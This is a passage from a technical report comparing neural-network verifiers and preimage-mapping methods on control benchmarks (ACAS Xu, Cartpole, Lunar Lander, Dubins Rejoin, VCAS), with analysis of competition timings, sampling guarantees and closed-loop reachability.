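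Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which gives 186 queries. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the intruder is far away and much slower. It doesn't restrict the intruder's direction or heading, so the input set is large.

The other policies come from reinforcement learning. In Lunar Lander, the agent fires the engines of a small craft to land it on a pad. In Dubins Rejoin, an aircraft moving in two dimensions has to rejoin a formation behind a lead aircraft. According to Müller and colleagues, Veena Krish of Stony Brook University proposed these two tasks and Cartpole for the 2022 competition. In each query, the verifier checks whether bounded sensor noise around a given state can change the policy's command.

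A policy like the one for Lunar Lander chooses among four commands. To prove that noise doesn't change its choice, a verifier has to show that the chosen command scores higher than each of the other three everywhere in the noise box. This property only requires consistency, so a policy that always chooses the same wrong command also satisfies it.

| | ACAS Xu | Cartpole, Lunar Lander, Dubins Rejoin |
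|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 | 4 to 8 |
| Hidden units | 300, in six layers | 128 to 512 |
| Input set | often a large region | a small box around one state |
| Queries in 2022 | 186 | 296 |
| Time limit per query | 116 seconds | 73 seconds on average, at most |

The last figure follows from a rule that the time limits within one benchmark may total at most six hours. Limits could differ between queries.

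### How the competition measures time

VNN-COMP lets each team choose its hardware from a short list of rented machines. In 2022, nearly all of these cost about three dollars an hour. For that price, a team could rent either 64 processor cores without a graphics processor or 8 to 32 cores with one. The running times therefore compare verifiers on machines that cost about the same but may have different hardware.

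The organisers also subtract start-up time. They run every tool on trivial networks, take its shortest run as its overhead, and deduct this from all its other times. Müller and colleagues justify the correction by noting that loading a software library and acquiring a graphics processor can take about five seconds, far longer than a query that takes a tenth of a second. They argue that in practice a user would start the tool once and then run many queries. That is reasonable, but it means the published times apply only to users who work this way.

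The overall ranking is a poor guide to how well tools verify control policies. On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, and in 2022 most of them were image classifiers. Marabou entered only about half of the benchmarks and finished seventh of eleven with 372 points, against 1,275 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. On the reinforcement-learning policies, however, Marabou earned 98.4 of 100 points.

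### Most policy queries took less than a second

Of the 296 policy queries, 193 were safe and 103 had a counterexample. The table below shows how many queries each tool answered, its start-up time, and its times on two of the safe queries, one easy and one harder. The query times exclude start-up.

| Tool | Main method | Start-up (s) | Easy query (s) | Harder query (s) | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
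| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 6.7 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 296 |
| MN-BaB | linear bounds and joint constraints, branch and bound | 8.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 296 |
| VeriNet | linear bounds and linear programs, branch and bound | 3.4 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 296 |
| PeregriNN | interval bounds and linear programs, splitting | 1.3 | 0.23 | 1.80 | 296 |
| nnenum | star sets and simpler enclosures, splitting | 0.9 | 0.04 | 5.49 | 294 |
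| Marabou | constraint solving and bounds, splitting | 0.2 | 0.10 | 6.18 | 294 |
| Debona | linear bounds | 2.0 | 0.06 | no answer | 252 |
| AveriNN | over-approximation only | 3.1 | 4.18 | no answer | 100 |

(Two further entrants, CGDTest and VeraPak, mainly search for counterexamples. They answered few of these queries, and some of CGDTest's answers were wrong.)

The speed bonuses show that most queries were easy. The rules treated all times under a second as equal and ignored differences of up to 0.2 seconds, so several tools could share the top bonus on one query. α,β-CROWN received it on all 296 queries, VeriNet on 292, MN-BaB on 288, nnenum on 283, Marabou on 278 and PeregriNN on 271. The six tools missed it 68 times in total, so on at least 228 queries (77 per cent) all six received it and the choice among them did not affect the speed bonus.

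The rest of the difference came from 18 queries on which Marabou missed the top bonus. It did not answer two of them, and the other 16 took it 71 seconds in total, about as long as the remaining 278 queries combined. VeriNet needed less than 9 seconds for the same 16. Almost all of these 16 were proofs of safety, for which a solver has to rule out a violation in every case, whereas a search for a counterexample can stop at the first one it finds.

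AveriNN is the only tool in the table whose method always over-approximates, and it was the slowest. It merges similar units to get a smaller network and then computes an enclosure of the outputs. Its slowness is poor evidence against approximate verification in general, because its developers describe it as an unoptimised proof of concept and ran it on a machine with two processor cores. The 2022 results therefore contain no serious test of a purely approximate verifier on these policies.

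### Reading a plot of cumulative time

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare verifiers on the same four tasks. They report that many methods perform similarly on ACAS Xu but differ on the reinforcement-learning tasks, where bound propagation consistently outperforms exact solvers as the number of queries grows. They found that α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, a verification toolbox written in Julia, scale best.

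The evidence is a plot with the number of verified properties on the horizontal axis and cumulative computation time on the vertical axis, so a lower curve means a faster tool. The slope at any point is the time the next query took, so a curve bends upwards when the tool reaches its hard queries. A curve that stops early means the tool verified fewer properties, and the plot leaves out the time it spent on the others.

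Suppose tool A takes 0.3 seconds for each of 100 queries, while tool B takes 0.05 seconds for each of 95 queries and 6 seconds for each of the other five. Plots of such times usually sort each tool's queries from fastest to slowest, which puts tool B's five slow queries at the end of its curve.

| Queries solved | Tool A, cumulative (s) | Tool B, cumulative (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
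| 95 | 28.5 | 4.75 |
| 98 | 29.4 | 22.75 |
| 100 | 30.0 | 34.75 |

Tool B is six times faster than tool A on 95 per cent of the queries, but its curve still ends above A's. A therefore scales better on this set of queries, but B would be the better choice for a user whose queries are all easy, which the right-hand end of the plot alone does not show.

(The plots in the VNN-COMP reports look similar but mean something else. They show how many queries a tool solved within a given time per query, so their vertical axis does not accumulate.)

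The survey's finding is therefore compatible with the 2022 times. If Marabou spends half its solving time on 16 queries, its cumulative curve will bend upwards near the end, even though it answered nearly all the other queries in the shortest time the scoring could register. The curves also depend on whether start-up time is included, which is unclear from the survey's caption and discussion.

In this report's terms, both the "bound propagation" verifiers and the "exact solvers" count as exact. Marzari and colleagues list α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl as sound and complete, with the reservation about exhaustive branching. They found that searching for an exact answer with many quickly computed bounds was faster than searching with fewer, slower solver calls.

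Bound propagation does not guarantee speed either. Debona was developed from the 2020 version of VeriNet and also relies on propagated linear bounds, yet it left 44 of the 296 policy queries unanswered, while the 2022 version of VeriNet answered them all. Debona failed on some queries that Marabou answered in 0.3 seconds. The quality of a tool's implementation and splitting rules seems to matter at least as much as the family it belongs to.

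### On ACAS Xu the tools did not all perform alike

The 2022 competition also ran the full ACAS Xu set as an unscored benchmark. nnenum solved all 186 queries within the 116-second limit, α,β-CROWN solved 185, and MN-BaB solved 156. When these properties were first verified, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

The 2022 results reverse the survey's pattern. MN-BaB answered every policy query but left 30 ACAS Xu queries open, whereas nnenum did best on ACAS Xu and missed two policy queries. One likely reason is that the survey's ACAS Xu plot covers only property 1, while the competition used all ten. The teams may also have put less work into tuning for a benchmark that earned no points. MN-BaB's developers, for example, tuned it by choosing its verification mode by hand for each type of network.

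So the finding that two tools are "similar on ACAS Xu" covers only one property and shouldn't be used to predict how they will compare on a different collision-avoidance query. The two comparisons also can't be merged into one ranking, because several of the tools changed substantially between 2022 and 2026.

### When the trade-off matters

On an easy query, an exact verifier can stop after its first bound, just as an approximate one does. The approximate verifier saves time only on hard queries, where the first bound is inconclusive, because it returns "unknown" instead of continuing. This saving matters only if hard queries are common and the user can accept "unknown" as a result. Four factors determine how common hard queries are and how long they take.

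At least in this range, larger networks are not necessarily slower to verify. The largest policies in the 2022 set had 512 hidden units, and their queries rarely took the leading tools more than a second. The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 units, but many of their queries were much harder. Depth is one difference, since bounds loosen with each of the ACAS Xu networks' six layers.

Verification time also depends on the size of the input set. If the noise is very small, the first bound is usually enough to prove the decision safe. If it is large, the command often changes and a search soon finds a counterexample. The hard queries lie between these extremes, where the policy is safe, but only by a narrow margin.

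Another benchmark, from 2022, shows how larger input sets can affect the verification of small networks. Its networks were about the same size as the policies, but they predicted how likely a dynamical system is to be in a given state. On one query, α,β-CROWN took 1.1 seconds and nnenum 1.5, while VeriNet took 36, MN-BaB 64 and PeregriNN 85, and Marabou gave no answer. All six verifiers are complete, and three combine linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Choosing the right complete verifier can thus save more time than choosing an approximate one.

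Start-up time can reverse the ranking. If a user launched the program anew for each of the 296 policy queries, as a simple script might, α,β-CROWN would take 33 minutes just to start up, and MN-BaB would take 40. Marabou would take one minute to start up and a little over two to solve the queries it answers. Even if its two unanswered queries ran for 73 seconds each, it would finish in about six minutes.

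If the user loads each tool once instead, α,β-CROWN takes about a minute and a half for the whole set, at roughly 0.3 seconds per query. Marabou takes almost five minutes, half of it on the two queries it can't solve. α,β-CROWN takes 6.5 seconds longer to start but saves 5.7 seconds on a query like the harder one in the table, so two such queries make up for the slower start. If all the queries were easy, Marabou would remain faster overall.

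Small differences in time per query matter when an analysis needs many queries. Müller and colleagues note that the policies came from work on closed-loop robustness, which requires solving a single-decision check repeatedly. An analysis that checks 200 time steps from each of 1,000 starting states needs 200,000 queries. These take just under three hours at 0.05 seconds each and almost 17 hours at 0.3 seconds each, so a difference that the competition rounds away can determine whether the analysis finishes overnight.

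This calculation assumes that the queries run one after another, as they did in the competition. On most of the first 200 policy queries, α,β-CROWN took between 0.29 and 0.36 seconds, whether the answer was "safe" or "unsafe". Such uniform times suggest that the time went to a fixed overhead per call rather than to solving the query. A graphics processor can bound many boxes at once, so checking the queries in batches should spread this overhead across them. Müller and colleagues list a batch mode among their ideas for future competitions. The 2022 times were measured without one, so they probably understate how well tools that use graphics processors would do in a large analysis.

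### Standings in 2024 and 2025

Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the speed bonus was already gone by 2024, so the places in the next table are not a ranking by speed. The penalty for a wrong answer had also risen from 100 points in 2022 to 150.

The 2025 benchmark list in Kaulen and colleagues no longer includes the Cartpole, Lunar Lander and Dubins Rejoin set. It still includes ACAS Xu, along with three other control benchmarks. In one, verifiers check whether the output of a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera images stays close to that of a simpler linear model. Another, cersyve, consists of neural certificates, networks whose properties imply that a control system is safe. In the third, LSNC-ReLU, verifiers check whether a learned controller for a quadrotor is stable. The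 table shows which of these benchmarks each team said it entered.

| Tool | Place 2024 | Place 2025 | ACAS Xu | Taxiing | Certificates | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| PyRAT | 2 | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CORA | 7 | 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| nnenum | 4 | 6 | yes | yes | no | no |
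| SobolBox | – | 7 | yes | yes | yes | no |

α,β-CROWN won both times, as it had in 2022. The places below it are less stable. NeuralSAT rose from last to second within a year under the same scoring, although the set of benchmarks had grown from 20 to 25. Marabou came third in 2024 and did not compete in 2025. (Under an alternative scoring scheme for 2025, NNV and nnenum swap places.)

The right-hand columns are more useful than the overall ranks to someone verifying a control policy, because a tool's rank can depend mostly on networks unrelated to control. All seven tools entered ACAS Xu, but only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered the quadrotor benchmark, even though its network has 275 parameters and six inputs. CORA finished fourth overall while entering just one of the four control benchmarks.

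The standings also cannot show whether exact or approximate methods are better, because nearly every entrant mixes them. NNV first simulates the network to look for counterexamples. If it finds none, it computes a loose enclosure of the outputs, then a tighter one, and uses exact star sets only if the property is still undecided. nnenum also uses star sets and has added CROWN-style bounds. NeuralSAT combines over-approximations of the network with the clause learning of satisfiability solvers, which records why a case failed so that similar cases can be ruled out. For some smaller networks, α,β-CROWN tightens the ranges with its own bounds and then runs a mixed-integer solver.

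The exception is SobolBox, which can return "safe" with high confidence but without proof, so it is not a sound verifier in the sense used here. It samples inputs systematically, then uses local search to find more extreme outputs, and it finished last.

Recent gains in speed have come from improving the mixture. α,β-CROWN's developers say that a new technique, which discards the parts of a region already proved safe and tightens the bounds on the rest, cut the running time for verifying stability certificates by more than half. The figure is their own, from a paper then under review. If it holds up, tighter bounds have made an exact verifier faster, because tightening them took less time than it saved by leaving fewer cases to check.

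## How much precision is lost when unsafe regions are mapped approximately or by sampling?

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) tests a sampling method on VCAS, a small collision-avoidance benchmark. The method took 0.3 seconds to map 90.5 per cent of the states in which the network gives a particular advisory, and about 0.06 per cent of the mapped volume was wrong. Exact enumeration took an hour and 46 minutes. The approximate methods stopped once they reached a preset target of 90 per cent, so the missing 9.5 per cent does not measure what sampling loses. Sampling gives up proof, since a small share of the map may be wrong and nobody knows which part.

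### Mapping is harder than checking

A single-decision check has to find one unsafe state in a box or show that there is none, while mapping a preimage requires finding every state that leads to a given output. An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and the matching problem in the complexity class #P ("sharp P") is to count the solutions. The states in a continuous box can also be counted, because rounding to a computer's precision leaves finitely many of them. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P.

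Counting a neural network's unsafe inputs was already known to be #P-hard. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024) show that mapping them is also #P-hard, because anyone with a complete list of separate unsafe regions can add up their volumes to get the count. They also note that, unless P = NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee a count within even a constant factor of the truth. Such an estimate would be zero exactly when no unsafe state exists, so it would also settle the NP-hard question of whether there is one.

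Random sampling avoids this obstacle but introduces a different kind of error. With 10,000 random states, the estimated unsafe share of a box is within about one percentage point of the true share 95% of the time, regardless of the network's size. That margin is too coarse for measuring very small unsafe regions, and the estimate doesn't show where the unsafe states are.

### Exact pieces and proven polytopes

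The two-unit network from earlier shows how the methods differ. Its output is y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. If outputs up to 1 are safe, the safe states cover 2.75 of the input square's 4 units of area.

Matoba and Fleuret's exact method (2020) splits the input space into the pieces on which the network is linear. On each piece, the condition on the output becomes a set of linear inequalities on the state, so the safe part is a polytope. The example has four pieces, with safe areas of 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, for a total of 2.75.

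PREMAP, by Zhang and colleagues, uses linear bounds instead. It first expresses the wanted output as margins, each of which is the wanted command's score minus another command's score. For "fire the main engine" in Lunar Lander, there are three margins, one for each of the other commands. PREMAP then computes a linear lower bound on each margin that is valid over the whole box. Where all the lower bounds are at least zero, the policy certainly fires the main engine, and those states form a polytope inside the true preimage. Linear upper bounds on the same margins give a polytope that contains the whole preimage.

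PREMAP tunes the slopes of its bounds to enlarge the polytope, whereas an ordinary verifier tunes them to improve the worst case. It estimates the polytope's volume from random states, using a smooth score that gives partial credit to states just outside the polytope. Early polytopes are often empty, and a plain count of the states inside would then give the optimiser no direction for improvement. PREMAP then splits the box with the largest estimated gap between polytope and preimage and computes new bounds on both parts. It repeats this until the estimated coverage reaches the target or the number of splits reaches a limit.

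In the example, the first bound, y ≤ x₁ + 2, proves safety only where x₁ ≤ −1, which is one edge of the square, so coverage is zero. After a split at x₁ = 0, the bound on the left half is (2x₁ + 4)/3, which proves all states with x₁ ≤ −0.5 safe. The bound on the right half proves no states safe, so coverage is 36 per cent. If PREMAP splits on the signs of the two hidden units instead, coverage rises to 48 per cent after one split, 76 after two and 100 after three. By then it has produced the same four pieces as exact enumeration.

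PREMAP proves each polytope correct using linear bounds alone, so a bad random sample can lead to a poor split but cannot produce a false polytope. The coverage it reports, however, is an estimate. This is probably why Marzari and colleagues label its guarantee "Sound / Probabilistic" in their 2026 survey.

### Sampling in place of bounds

The left half of the square is entirely safe, although PREMAP's bound proved only half of it. ε-ProVe would probably accept the whole left half at once. It runs the network on a few thousand random states in a box and finds the smallest and largest outputs. If all the outputs are safe, it accepts the box as safe. If all are unsafe, it marks the box unsafe, and if they are mixed, it cuts the box in half and tries again. It leaves out boxes that are still mixed when they reach a minimum size. Accepting the left half gives 73 per cent coverage after one split,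 twice what PREMAP's bounds achieved with the same split.

Bounds enclose the true range of a network's outputs, so they may include values that the network never produces. A sampled range lies inside the true one and can miss values that the network does produce. Sampling can therefore make a box look safer than it is, but never less safe.

Repeated halving also means that ε-ProVe needs many small boxes to follow the boundary between two actions, which usually runs at an angle to the axes. RF-ProVe, the newer method, aims for fewer boxes. It runs the network on 20,000 random states and trains many decision trees on the results. Each tree splits the input box along one variable at a time, up to five splits deep. Each is trained on a different random selection of the states, so the trees split in different places. RF-ProVe collects the boxes in which all the training states have the wanted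 output, tests each box with fresh random states, and discards any box that fails even one test. It also removes duplicates, and it stops when the estimated coverage reaches the target.

The fresh test can still miss a thin unsafe corner. Suppose a tree in the example outputs the box with x₁ from −1 to 0.05. Two corners of this box, which together make up 0.12 per cent of it, are unsafe. A test with 1,379 random states misses both corners 19 per cent of the time and then accepts the box.

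### How many samples a region needs

The figure of 1,379 comes from a short calculation. Let p be the true share of a box that has the wanted output. The chance that n independent random states all have it is pⁿ. If p is below a required share R, this chance is below Rⁿ. To keep the chance of accepting such a box below δ, n must therefore satisfy

n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

With δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, the formula gives 6.908 / 0.005013, or 1,379 samples after rounding up. The result does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs. Both sampling methods take the formula from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. A high required share drives up the number of samples. If only one state in a million may be wrong, the same confidence takes 6.9 million samples per box.

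The 99.9 per cent confidence applies to the test, not to the boxes that pass it. If nearly all the boxes a method tries are slightly too impure, many of the boxes it accepts may also be too impure.

RF-ProVe's confidence applies to each box separately, not to the whole map. Marzari and colleagues state that up to 1,024 boxes need fewer than 1.5 million samples in total, which is consistent with 1,379 samples per box, or 1.41 million. A 99.9 per cent guarantee for all 1,024 boxes together would take 2,761 samples per box, or 2.8 million. On Dubins Rejoin, RF-ProVe returned 136 boxes. If the confidence for each is 99.9 per cent, the confidence that all of them meet the requirement is about 87 per cent. It is lower still if one counts the boxes that the test rejected, since each was another chance to accept a bad box. Restoring 99.9 per cent confidence for all 136 boxes together would take about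 2,360 samples per box, only 71 per cent more.

ε-ProVe does give the stronger guarantee. Its theorem raises the number of samples with the number of regions, and its developers find that 3,250 per box are enough for up to 10,000 regions. They use 3,500 in their experiments.

RF-ProVe's guarantee has two further weaknesses. First, RF-ProVe accepts a box without a fresh test if it already contains 1,379 training states with the wanted output. The formula assumes these states are an independent sample, but they aren't, because the tree drew the box around them. Second, the boxes may overlap. Two boxes can share most of their correct volume while each adds its own errors, so the error share of the combined map can exceed the 0.5 per cent allowed for each box.

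Both sampling papers also prove a minimum coverage, but their experiments are far from meeting the conditions of the proofs. For four inputs and trees five cuts deep, RF-ProVe's theorem requires about 1.4 billion training states, while its experiments use 20,000. With R = 0.995 and eight inputs, ε-ProVe's theorem applies only if the smallest allowed box is more than half as wide as the whole domain. In practice, coverage therefore has to be measured, which is a minor weakness because it can be estimated to within about a percentage point from ten thousand random states.

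### The four methods compared

VCAS advises pilots whether to climb or descend. Each of its nine networks scores nine advisories from four inputs: the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their two climb rates, and the time until they are no longer separated horizontally. The task was to map the states in which "clear of conflict" scores highest. The VCAS rows give averages over the nine networks. The other tasks are the three reinforcement-learning benchmarks from the verifier competition, each with a single policy. Marzari and colleagues ran everything on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-9700K processor and an RTX 2070 graphics card, and averaged results over three random starts.

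| Task and target coverage | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS, 90% | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Cartpole, 75% | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
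| Lunar Lander, 75% | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubins Rejoin, 90% | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 |

Except on the last task, the coverage figures mostly match the targets, so the useful comparison is how long each method took to reach roughly the same coverage. RF-ProVe was 43 times as fast as PREMAP on VCAS, 7 times as fast on Cartpole and 1.4 times as fast on Lunar Lander.

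The developers write that RF-ProVe needs less computation time across all the reinforcement-learning tasks, but ε-ProVe was more than twice as fast on Cartpole and almost five times as fast on Lunar Lander. RF-ProVe's clearer advantage is its smaller map, which has 42 boxes on Lunar Lander compared with ε-ProVe's 440. A person can inspect a few dozen boxes, and a short list also helps a program that must look up the current state at every time step.

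The fresh tests take up much of RF-ProVe's running time and provide most of its precision. Without them, the error on Lunar Lander rose from 0.3 to 3.54 per cent while the time fell from 59 to 20 seconds, and Dubins Rejoin showed a similar pattern. On Cartpole the error was only 0.39 per cent without the tests, so they made little difference.

PREMAP may have reached only 78.7 per cent on Dubins Rejoin because of an iteration limit. It starts with one region and adds one at each split, and its developers used a limit of 1,000 iterations in their own tests. The run in the RF-ProVe comparison ended with 1,002 regions, which suggests that it stopped at this limit. In the developers' earlier tests, the target for all three policies was 75 per cent, and PREMAP reached it on the same Dubins Rejoin box in 590 seconds with 677 regions. The RF-ProVe comparison raised the target to 90 per cent for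 this task alone.

The table has no exact result for the three larger policies because Matoba and Fleuret's method cannot handle networks of that size. Coverage for these policies is therefore measured against a preimage volume estimated from random states, which can miss a small disconnected part of the preimage.

Networks small enough for an exact count give better evidence of how much sampling loses when it isn't stopped at a target. Marzari and colleagues tested ε-ProVe on two networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. On the first, it found 78.5 per cent of the domain safe in 0.4 seconds, while the exact calculation gave 79.1 per cent and took 234 minutes. On the second, it found 43.69 per cent safe in 0.3 seconds, compared with an exact 44.46 per cent after 196 minutes. Both times, it found more than 98 per cent of the safe area. But two inputs are an easy case, because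 the number of small boxes along a boundary grows quickly with each additional input.

### Why exact enumeration took so long

The factor of about 500 between exact enumeration and PREMAP on VCAS is weak evidence about exact methods in general. Each VCAS network has one hidden layer of 21 units, which allows 2²¹ on-off patterns, or about 2.1 million. But the test fixes the other aircraft's climb rate, so only three inputs vary, and 21 units can divide a three-dimensional space into at most 1,562 pieces.

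Timings from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the exact program goes through every on-off pattern of the hidden units. It took 3,175 seconds on average on a parking task with two inputs and 20 hidden units. On VCAS, which had one more hidden unit, the average almost exactly doubled to 6,363 seconds. Both averages work out at 3.03 milliseconds per pattern. If this reading is right, more than 99.9 per cent of the time on VCAS went to patterns that match no state.

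At the same speed, processing the 1,562 possible pieces would take about five seconds, plus the time needed to find them. An efficient exact method might therefore match PREMAP's 12.8 seconds on this network and return the complete preimage. This is the only task with an exact baseline, so the apparent trade-off between speed and precision may be largely due to the exact program being slow. A more efficient exact method would not help much with Cartpole, where two hidden layers of 64 units allow up to 4.6 × 10¹¹ pieces, which would take 44 years to process at the same speed.

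### PREMAP2 narrows the gap to sampling

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2, a faster version of PREMAP that is still sound. PREMAP2 gets more from each split because, when it fixes the sign of one hidden unit, it also tightens the ranges of the inputs and of units in earlier and later layers. It next splits the unit whose relaxation it estimates loosens the final bound most, whereas PREMAP chose the unit that divided the random states most evenly. It also draws new random states when a region has too few left, and skips the slow optimisation for regions where no sampled state falls in the preimage.

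They compared both versions on four cores of a server processor, without a graphics card, and stopped each run after ten minutes. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Task | Target | PREMAP coverage | PREMAP time (s) | PREMAP2 coverage | PREMAP2 time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90% | 90.5% | 3.9 | 96.4% | 0.8 |
| Cartpole | 75% | 26.6% | 600 | 77.6% | 20.6 |
| Lunar Lander | 75% | 48.8% | 600 | 75.0% | 30.0 |
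| Dubins Rejoin | 75% | 0% | 600 | 46.5% | 596 |

Part of this improvement comes from the test conditions. Björklund and colleagues made both versions split on hidden units, although they acknowledge that splitting the inputs works better for some of these tasks. On Dubins Rejoin, the choice of what to split mattered more than the version of the program. The original PREMAP had covered 75.1 per cent of the same preimage in 183 seconds with input splits, while PREMAP2 covered 46.5 per cent after ten minutes with hidden-unit splits.

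PREMAP2 appears to narrow the speed gap between proof and sampling. On VCAS it took 0.8 seconds, against 0.3 for RF-ProVe, and reached higher coverage with no errors. On Cartpole it took 20.6 seconds against 4.5. The comparison is rough because the two sets of times come from different machines, and the VCAS figure for PREMAP2 seems to describe one network instead of an average over nine. But it suggests that, for small policies, a map with proof takes about three to five times as long as a sampled one, down from 43 times in the earlier VCAS comparison.

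### Gaps in a map of safe states and in a map of danger

The properties specify which action the policy chooses: "clear of conflict" in VCAS, "push left" in Cartpole, "fire the main engine" in Lunar Lander, and the first setting of both rudder and throttle in Dubins Rejoin. None of these mapped outputs is unsafe in itself, because whether an action is right depends on the state. In the Cartpole box, for example, the pole leans left and is falling further left, so pushing left is usually correct.

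If the action is right throughout the box, the map shows safe states, and an under-approximation is cautious. A system could use the learned policy inside the map and a simple backup controller elsewhere. With 75 per cent coverage, the backup would take over unnecessarily in a quarter of the safe volume, which reduces performance but not safety.

If the action is dangerous, the same 75 per cent coverage misses a quarter of the unsafe region. Marzari and colleagues suggest that maps of unsafe regions could help a system avoid risky states during operation. This use needs an over-approximation, which PREMAP and PREMAP2 can compute, often faster than an under-approximation. For Dubins Rejoin, PREMAP2 took 2.1 seconds to enclose the whole preimage in a region 24 per cent larger, while its under-approximation was still incomplete after ten minutes.

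The meaning of the error column also depends on whether the map shows unsafe or safe states. A state wrongly included in a map of unsafe states causes a false alarm, whereas one wrongly included in a map of safe states causes the system to rely on the policy when it should not.

A sampling method can map unsafe regions more cautiously by mapping the safe states and treating everything else as unsafe, but this loses precision. In a test on one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe marked 97.47 per cent of the domain as safe, while the safe share estimated from a million random states was 99.25 per cent. Treating the states it did not mark as safe as unsafe would exclude 2.53 per cent of the domain, more than three times the estimated unsafe share of 0.75 per cent.

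Even this larger margin doesn't guarantee that the region marked safe contains no unsafe states. The method allows up to 0.5 per cent of that region's volume to be unsafe, which is 0.49 per cent of the domain and equal to almost two thirds of all the unsafe states on this network. The actual error may be much smaller, but a guarantee stated as a share of the safe volume becomes weak when unsafe states are rare.

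### A 0.5 per cent error over 200 steps

A policy may make hundreds of decisions in a single run, so a small share of wrong states can add up. Suppose a run lasts 200 steps inside a map of safe states, and at each step the system has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of being in a wrongly included state. The chance that this happens at least once is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

The result is 45 per cent with the 0.3 per cent error that RF-ProVe showed on the three larger tasks, and 11 per cent with the 0.06 per cent error on VCAS.

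These figures illustrate the scale of the problem but do not predict accidents. The policy's next decision may correct a wrong one, and consecutive states are not independent. Bad steps tend to come together because the cart barely moves between one step and the next. An error rate of 0.5 per cent per step could affect only 0.5 per cent of runs, if those runs are in a wrong state throughout, or every run, if each passes through a wrong state exactly once, at a random step.

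The rate per step is an assumption. RF-ProVe's guarantee applies to states drawn uniformly from a box, but a running policy could avoid the wrong 0.5 per cent entirely or pass through it constantly. There is some reason to worry about the second case, because a box whose random tests all passed is most likely to be wrong at its edges and corners, where it reaches slightly across the boundary between two actions. A policy that balances a pole by switching between left and right keeps crossing this boundary.

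PREMAP2 partly addresses this by letting the user weight states by importance. If the weights matched how often the policy visits each state, coverage would measure the share of visited states on the map instead of a share of volume. Björklund and colleagues tried weights on image classifiers and an income-prediction network, not on control policies. They warn that weights concentrated on a small part of the domain require many more random states for a reliable estimate.

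### PT-LiRPA: sampling for a single decision

Sampling can also speed up the check of a single decision. PT-LiRPA (2025) extends linear bounds with sampling. Marzari and colleagues write in their survey that it bounds the probability of an unsafe action in a region without assuming a particular type of sensor noise.

Linear bounds depend on the range of each hidden unit's input, and in deeper layers the computed ranges are often too wide. Suppose the input of a second-layer unit lies between 0.1 and 2, but the computed range is −1 to 3. The verifier must then treat the unit as unstable, and the unit's upper bound line is 0.75 at zero, where the true output is 0. If the verifier instead estimates the range from randomly sampled states, it might get 0.12 to 1.97. The unit then appears to stay on, so the verifier treats it as linear and loses no precision on it.

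The random states may miss part of the unit's input range. If the input falls to −0.05 in some corner of the box, the unit switches off there, and a bound that treats it as always on may be invalid. A "safe" result based on sampled ranges therefore lacks the soundness of an α,β-CROWN proof, which is why the survey lists PT-LiRPA as probabilistic.

Running the policy on 1,379 random states and checking its actions would be a much simpler way to get a probabilistic guarantee for one box. The advantage of sampled ranges is that the linear bound also covers unsampled states, provided all the hidden units stay within their sampled ranges. The check can therefore miss an unsafe action only in a state where at least one unit leaves its range.

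## What happens to speed and tightness when the policy runs in closed loop?

A closed-loop verifier uses the set of states it computes for one time step as the starting set for the next, so a loose bound affects every later step. Whether the error shrinks or grows rapidly depends less on how tightly the verifier bounds each action than on whether it tracks which states lead to which actions. Tighter methods can even finish sooner, because narrow sets often take less computation in later steps.

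Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) note in *POLAR* that it is undecidable whether a nonlinear system with a neural-network controller can reach a given state, so no verifier can give an exact answer for every closed loop. Exact methods exist for special cases, such as a ReLU policy in a linear environment that moves in discrete steps. For most other systems, tools compute an over-approximation of the reachable set.

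### A stable loop with exploding bounds

In a simple example, the environment's state is a single number x that updates by x′ = x + u, and the policy chooses u = −0.5x. Each step halves the state, because x′ = x − 0.5x = 0.5x.

Suppose x starts between −1 and 1. A verifier that handles the policy and the environment separately first computes the range of u, which is −0.5 to 0.5. It then adds this to the range of x and gets −1.5 to 1.5 for x′. But x′ can reach 1.5 only if x = 1 and u = 0.5, and the policy outputs −0.5 when x = 1. The verifier starts the next step from this wider range and repeats the error.

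| Step | True set | Computed set if u is treated as independent of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
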